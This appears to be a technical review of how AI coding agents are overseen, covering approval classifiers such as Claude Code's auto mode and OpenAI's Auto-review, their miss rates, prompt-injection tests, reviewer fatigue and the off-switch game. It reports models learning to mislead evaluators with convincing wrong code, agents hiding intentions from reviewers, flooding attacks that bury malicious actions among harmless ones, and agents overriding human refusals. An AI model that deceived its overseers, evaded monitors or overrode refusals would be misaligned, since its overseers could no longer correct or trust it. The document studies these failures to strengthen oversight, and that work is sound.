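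Ensembles of five models beat single models, especially when their members were pretrained differently, but they still failed where all the members shared an error. Summaries came out too short when the summarizer was trained for factual accuracy and too long when it was trained for quality, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, as an ensemble grows, a language model trained on its average score approaches the result of training on the members' common expected score. If that score is biased, adding members only brings the language model closer to the biased result. In the folder example, the common score would be about 0.95 for both kinds.

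They also showed how optimization magnifies an error. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength *λ*, for moving away from the original model. With this penalty, if a response's score is 0.5 too high, its weight before normalization is too large by a factor of e^(0.5/*λ*), which is 2.7 at *λ* = 0.5 and about 22,000 at *λ* = 0.05.

### Pessimistic reward models

More recent methods build pessimism into the score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes fine-tuning a reward model to lower the scores of the responses it would select, while still training it to predict the human comparisons in its training data. Xu, Kang and colleagues then trained language models to write summaries, with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Without the penalty, the summaries beat human-written ones 40.8% of the time with the pessimistic reward model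 and 7.2% with the ordinary one. With the penalty, the ordinary reward model reached 40.2%, so the main benefit of pessimism was making the penalty unnecessary.

The method's guarantee assumes that the method can represent the true reward. The folder example violates that assumption because the approval model can't lower its estimate for results folders without also lowering it for temporary files, and the old verdicts contradict a lower estimate for temporary files.

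Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar responses instead. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses and used its prediction error as the margin. The network saw only problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. When the system chose among 512 answers, its accuracy was:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
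|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the best accuracy at any number of answers was 17.3% with the reward model alone and 18.5% with the penalty, so the penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked much better. The penalty helps when the errors are in unfamiliar cases. It would not help with the results folders, because they appear throughout the old records and have the same features as the other folders.

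*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) establishes a further limit on any such method. It measures how far a policy departs from ordinary behavior with a coefficient *C*\*, which is the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the original model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. Let *e* be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses. For *C*\* of 16 or more, every selection method in the worst case falls short of some policy with a coefficient of at most *C*\* by at least ¼√*C*\* · *e*.

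The folder example shows why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide. The approval model's root-mean-square error on the old mix is 0.19. An agent that deletes only results folders has a coefficient of 1/0.05, or 20. A standard inequality limits its average overestimate of approval to √20 times that error, or about 0.87, and the actual overestimate is 0.85. Huang and colleagues' algorithm limits how strongly selection can favor any response, and the algorithm's accuracy didn't fall as the number of candidates grew.

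### Claude Code's auto mode

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second reasons step by step, but only about actions that the first has flagged. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
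|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The value of the second stage depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage avoids about 809 needless blocks and lets about one more dangerous action through. It is worthwhile if a dangerous action does less damage than about 780 needless blocks. If one in 100 is dangerous, that threshold falls to 77. A block is also less disruptive than a question, because Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way. Claude Code turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

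A 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases, with an exact 95% upper bound of 28%. Another problem besides the small sample is that most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misread consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. More examples of dangerous commands wouldn't help much with misread consent, and Anthropic found no prompt change that fixed it without unacceptable drawbacks.

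The classifier also sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool output, because either could mislead it. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't check where the agent got the name.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches or canceling jobs. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. The published rates imply that the classifier reviewed 91 of the 142 and missed 64 (70%) of those. The other 51 never reached it, in large part because auto mode doesn't check edits to project files. These requests were much harder than ordinary work, so 81% is not an estimate of everyday performance.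 But the results do show that the 28% bound is of little use for predicting results on a different pool of cases.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports newer figures, in which auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89%) and human testers caught 13.6% of them. The upper bound on auto mode's miss rate in this test is about 13%. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the test measures how well auto mode recognizes danger more than how well it judges consent.

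Tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, give more direct evidence about misspecification. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including whether a repository was public and the state of its files, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Missing information therefore probably caused some of the errors.

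Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer, a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside the sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

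In a sample of internal use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. It blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases, so readers can't compute an upper bound on the 9.7% miss rate. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

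OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation states that the reviewer usually receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages. Anthropic withholds both from its classifier. OpenAI's reviewer has more evidence about what an action would do, but it is also more exposed to misleading text.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both systems for Anthropic against *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or in a file is meant to hijack the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With Auto-review, 5.83% of the attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but with only 72 scenarios, the upper bound on the share of scenarios where they are vulnerable is still 4%. The comparison is weak evidence about auto mode's classifier, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without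 it. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

### What can limit the damage

One option is to limit how hard the agent searches. In the folder example, the true approval rate is still just above the 0.90 threshold with two drafts per task, and falls below it with three. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much search a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain over ordinary responses is at most

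*σ*√(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, *K* is the allowed KL divergence from ordinary behavior, *σ* is the spread in true quality, and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given request. The useful amount of search therefore grows only with the logarithm of *M*. With *p* = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by 37%. In experiments over that range, a curve of this shape explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable score, although a plain logarithm fitted some of the results equally well.

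The theory assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality and that the reward model correctly captures what they imply. A misspecified approval model generally supports less search. At a minimum, a developer should collect verdicts using the same number of drafts per task that the agent will use later. Limiting search does not fix the original error, since an agent with one draft per task still deletes results folders.

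A rule that the agent must always ask before certain irreversible actions doesn't depend on the approval estimate. If the agent had to ask before deleting any folder without a backup, and those were exactly the results folders, it would ask 500 questions per 10,000 deletions and prevent 450 unapproved deletions. Selective risk would fall from 5.5% to 1%. A cruder rule that also covered a fifth of the temporary folders would need about five questions for each unapproved deletion it prevented, which is still worthwhile when such a deletion is as bad as ten questions. The rule has to use information that the approval model lacks, such as the list of backups. Auto mode now has a similar category of "hard denies," which includes sending secrets outside the organization. The classifier should never approve these actions, so a user who wants one must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

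A second approval model helps if it has different information. The coding tool Cursor also has a classifier for its agents' actions, and it can open files before deciding (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). A command that runs a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains, and models that see only the command can't determine which, however many are used. Cursor's developers also run the same case several times to find unstable verdicts, which usually mean that the policy is unclear. As with an ensemble, this doesn't reveal an error that the classifier makes every time.

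Random audits can reveal such an error. Suppose an overseer checks 20 random deletions and raises an alarm if at least five were wrong. At an even mix, the alarm goes off 98% of the time. At the original mix, it goes off only 0.4% of the time, because the overall refusal rate is exactly what the model predicts. In that case, the overseer has to look at what was refused. An audit of 200 deletions would turn up about 11 refusals, and about nine of them would concern results folders. A person could easily spot that pattern, even though the approval model can't represent it.

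### Where the error would show up

Fixed thresholds from selective prediction or conformal methods wouldn't reveal the error. Both kinds of folder have the same score, so no threshold separates them. The certificate applies to the mix of folders in the calibration set, so the developer would have to recalibrate on plans the agent chose with its full search.

In safe reinforcement learning, a test of the whole policy would expose the problem if the trial included that search. The overseer would refuse about 45 of 100 trial deletions at an even mix, instead of five or six. Methods that keep an estimate for each state and action would react slowly if the state didn't record what a folder held. After 1,000 new verdicts, including 455 refusals, the pooled lower bound would still be about 0.905 because the 10,000 old verdicts outweigh the new ones.

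A conservative bandit would have the same trouble with its bounds, but its running total would eventually force it to stop. With a baseline worth 0.9 and *α* = 0.1, the 10,000 early questions would have earned a credit of 900. At an even mix, each deletion uses an average of 0.265 of that credit. If the learner counted the rewards it received, it would return to asking after about 3,400 deletions, of which about 1,500 would be unapproved.

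An online conformal controller would respond fastest, if the overseer gave a verdict after each deletion. With a target of 5%, a step size of 0.02 and a starting threshold of 0.90, about three refusals would raise the threshold above the shared score, and the agent would ask about every folder. Each question would then lower the threshold slightly until the agent deleted something again. Over time the agent would act without asking on only about 11% of its decisions, which would keep unapproved deletions at 5% of all decisions. But the overseer would still refuse about 45% of the deletions it made, because the controller changes how often the agent asks without improving its choice of what to ask about.

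## When the overseer's answer is unreliable

Even an agent that correctly predicts the overseer's verdict can do harm if that verdict is a poor guide to whether the action is safe. For example, an overseer may approve the deletion of a shared branch without reading the request, and a perfect approval model would predict that approval. The *considered verdict* is the answer the overseer would give after reading the proposal carefully, with enough knowledge to judge it.

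Nearly every trigger treats asking as safe. If the answers can be wrong, asking has an error rate of its own.

### Adding up actions and answers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, evaluate an agent and its human reviewers as one system. The share of decisions that turn out right is

*R* = coverage × (1 − selective risk) + (1 − coverage) × *h*,

where *h* is the share of questions that get the right answer. Selective prediction certifies only the selective risk in the first term. A stricter threshold usually lowers that risk, but it also sends more decisions into the second term.

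Take the 500 verdicts from the fixed-sequence example, treat them as considered verdicts, and suppose the overseer's answers get worse as the questions multiply:

| Threshold | Questions | Actions that are right | Answers that are right | Total right | Total right if *h* stayed at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | 368 of 400 (92%) | 97 (97%) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 282 of 300 (94%) | 190 (95%) | 94.4% | 95.2% |
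| 0.95 | 300 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 270 (90%) | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| 0.99 | 400 | 98 of 100 (98%) | 340 (85%) | 87.6% | 97.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 100 questions. The agent and the tired overseer would each be right in 90 of those cases. But the overseer now gets ten more of the other 200 questions wrong, so the total number of correct decisions falls by ten. At 0.99, if 30 of the 100 lowest-scoring cases should be refused, the overseer could get the same 340 right by approving everything. The system is then no more reliable than an agent that never asks, although its selective risk is only 2%.

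The value of *c* for a question should therefore include the damage that question does to the overseer's other answers. Here, each extra question causes 0.1 errors on average. If all of those errors are wrong approvals, *c*/*C* is at least 0.1, even without counting the interruption.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and a threshold determined which audits would go to a clinician. No clinician reviewed them, and Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that *h* was 0.90. This capped the combined reliability of agent and clinician at 0.90, because the answers the agents kept were never that accurate. For a target of 0.85, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review, partly because the method adds a margin of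 0.05 when it chooses a threshold, which raised the target to the 0.90 cap.

They also calculated how accurate the reviewers had to be. At a target of 0.76, GPT-5.5 sent 21% of cases to review and needed reviewers who were right 66% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna sent 42% and needed reviewers who were right 89% of the time, so its result depends almost entirely on the assumption about *h*.

Treating *h* as constant is a simplification. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the agent selects which cases the reviewer sees, so an agent that asks rarely may send only the hardest ones. A stricter threshold adds easier cases, which should raise *h*, but it also gives the reviewer more work, which may lower *h*.

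### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the effect of that extra work. In the model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. Each review beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

Turan labeled 125 coding-agent actions by hand, 83 of which called for approval or blocking. Many were deliberately ambiguous or disguised. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and Turan simulated the reviewer at every possible threshold:

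| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a perfect reviewer, and penalties of 50 for letting through an action that should be blocked and 1 for a needless question, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. The safest escalation rate was well below that when the reviewer got tired.

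No people took part as reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the decline producing the peak is an assumption of the model. The simulation shows how fatigue could make extra questions harmful, but not where the peak lies for a real overseer. The labels are also open to dispute, because three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on them.

### What a high acceptance rate shows

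Anthropic calls the effect approval fatigue, and cites the fact that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that users have stopped reading, because careful and careless overseers have similar acceptance rates when few proposals are bad. If 2% of an agent's proposals deserve refusal, a perfect overseer approves 98% of all proposals, one who catches a tenth of the bad ones approves 99.8%, and one who never reads approves 100%.

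Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything they see. That doesn't show how carefully they read individual commands, because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command that lists files.

Planting a bad proposal is a better test. When Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, they blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, since people who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers may also have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code. Still, a fresh reviewer in Turan's model catches every bad proposal, while these testers caught only about one in six even early in a session. Most of the failures therefore can't be due to fatigue from earlier prompts, and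 asking fewer questions would not be enough to fix them.

Too many questions can also lead users to turn them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more favorable picture of users who approve fewer actions by hand. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting Claude in 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and advises policymakers against requiring approval for every action.

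The figures fit that interpretation but don't establish it. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and Claude Code's default settings at the time made newcomers approve each action. Interrupting also can't prevent an action that finishes before the user can react, such as deleting a branch. But in a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would ask eight questions per 1,000 actions, few enough for an overseer to read each one.

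### Misled overseers

Careful overseers can be wrong too. Developers often train language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared evaluators' judgments with known correct answers before and after such training. The models learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. On programming tasks, they wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators devised. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. The training rewarded whatever evaluators approved of, including wrong answers that looked correct, though no one had intended to train the models to deceive.

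Those models are now old, but people still struggle to judge an agent's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had planted a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

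Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are rough. Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded, but part of that time was spent on the repair.

Human overseers, unlike auto mode's classifier, usually read an agent's explanations, so persuasion remains a risk. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or denser as its user tires.

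### What the bound then certifies

Suppose 20% of the deletions an agent proposes deserve refusal, and the overseer catches one in ten of those, so the overseer approves 98% of all proposals. After 980 approvals in 1,000 verdicts, the 95% lower bound is about 0.97, and an agent with a threshold of 0.95 stops asking. The bound holds for how often the overseer clicks "approve," but the considered approval rate is 0.80. More verdicts only narrow the margin around 0.98. A random audit by the same overseer would also find about 2% of the actions wrong.

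If someone has measured how often the overseer catches bad proposals, the agent can correct for the ones it misses. Provided the overseer never refuses a good proposal, the share of proposals that deserved refusal is the refusal rate divided by the catch rate. Here, a 2% refusal rate and a 10% catch rate give 20%. At that catch rate, an agent with no refusals needs 598 approvals instead of 59 before the lower bound on considered approval exceeds 0.95.

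The catch rate has to come from similar overseers reviewing similar proposals. Dividing the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse by the testers' 13.6% would imply that 22% of all prompts deserve refusal, which is hard to believe. Users refuse commands for many reasons besides danger, and they may be more careful than the testers.

### Deferring to a fallible overseer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out when a capable agent should defer to a person rather than rely on its own judgment, even if that person is unreliable. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. The action is worth *U* to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0.

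A rational person who knows *U* allows the action only when it is worth at least 0. Deferring then avoids every bad outcome and keeps every good one, so it is never worse than the alternatives. Suppose a deletion is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. On average, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, doing nothing is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.9. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain about *U*, because it learns nothing from the answer.

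If the person has the same probability *q* of answering correctly whether the deletion is good or bad, asking is worth 1.4*q* − 0.5. This is better than acting when *q* exceeds 0.64. If the robot is 99% sure that the deletion is good, asking is better only when *q* exceeds 0.95. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

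The kind of error also matters. An overseer who approves everything gives the robot the same 0.4 as acting alone, so asking does no harm in a single decision apart from the burden of the question. Only an overseer who refuses good actions can make deferring worse than acting alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

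Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue against always deferring. Their robot receives orders, infers the person's preferences from them and does what those preferences imply, even if that means disobeying. With a correct model, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

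The weak point is the assumption that the model is correct. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model has irrelevant extra features obeys more. In the folder example, the overseer approved about 95% of the deletions that the approval model can't distinguish from deleting a results folder, so a refusal to approve that deletion looks like a mistake. An agent free to correct such mistakes would override the refusals that protect the results.

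Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. They also propose a warning sign for robots that infer preferences in one common way. Such a robot should almost always follow the first order it receives, so if it is inclined to disobey that order, its model of those preferences is probably missing a feature.

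These arguments support treating refusals and approvals differently. A refusal should be binding, because a wrong one usually only delays the work, except in cases like the half-moved database, and the agent can ask again with more information. An approval is evidence that the action is acceptable, but the evidence is weak if the overseer is tired or lacks the expertise to judge it.

### Protecting the answer

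The overseer can set a *question budget*, a daily limit on the agent's questions. The agent should use it on the actions with the highest expected loss, (1 − *p*)*C*, rather than those it is least confident about. A file edit with *p* = 0.80 that takes a minute to undo has an expected loss of 0.2 minutes. A deletion with *p* = 0.98 that would waste 500 minutes of a colleague's time has an expected loss of 10 minutes, so the agent should ask about the deletion first. When the budget runs out, irreversible actions have to wait.

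A budget can also protect against *flooding*, in which an attacker hides a malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, an attack using 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, no attack succeeded with fewer than about 100. However, a budget slows learning. At ten questions a day, collecting 59 approvals for each of 20 kinds of action takes 118 days.

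*Batching* combines many small questions into one about a plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative to approving each action. The plan should name the branches the agent will delete and mark the steps that can't be undone, or the overseer will be approving something as vague as "clean up."

*Delayed review* suits actions that the overseer can reverse. For example, the agent can move old branches to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting them, and the overseer can check the list when there is time. Learning how earlier work turned out may also improve the overseer's later answers. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain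 some of the gain, and participants' confidence hardly changed.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Two people who each catch 17% of dangerous commands would together catch 31% if their errors were independent. In Anthropic's test, the human testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. A second reviewer with relevant expertise should add more than one who is simply available. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends choosing someone who doesn't benefit from the approval.

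With any of these designs, the team still has to measure *h*. It can occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a bad proposal and record whether the overseer refuses it. If the overseer catches 29 in a row, the 95% lower bound on the catch rate is 0.90. Each test uses one of the overseer's questions, so it has to count against the budget.
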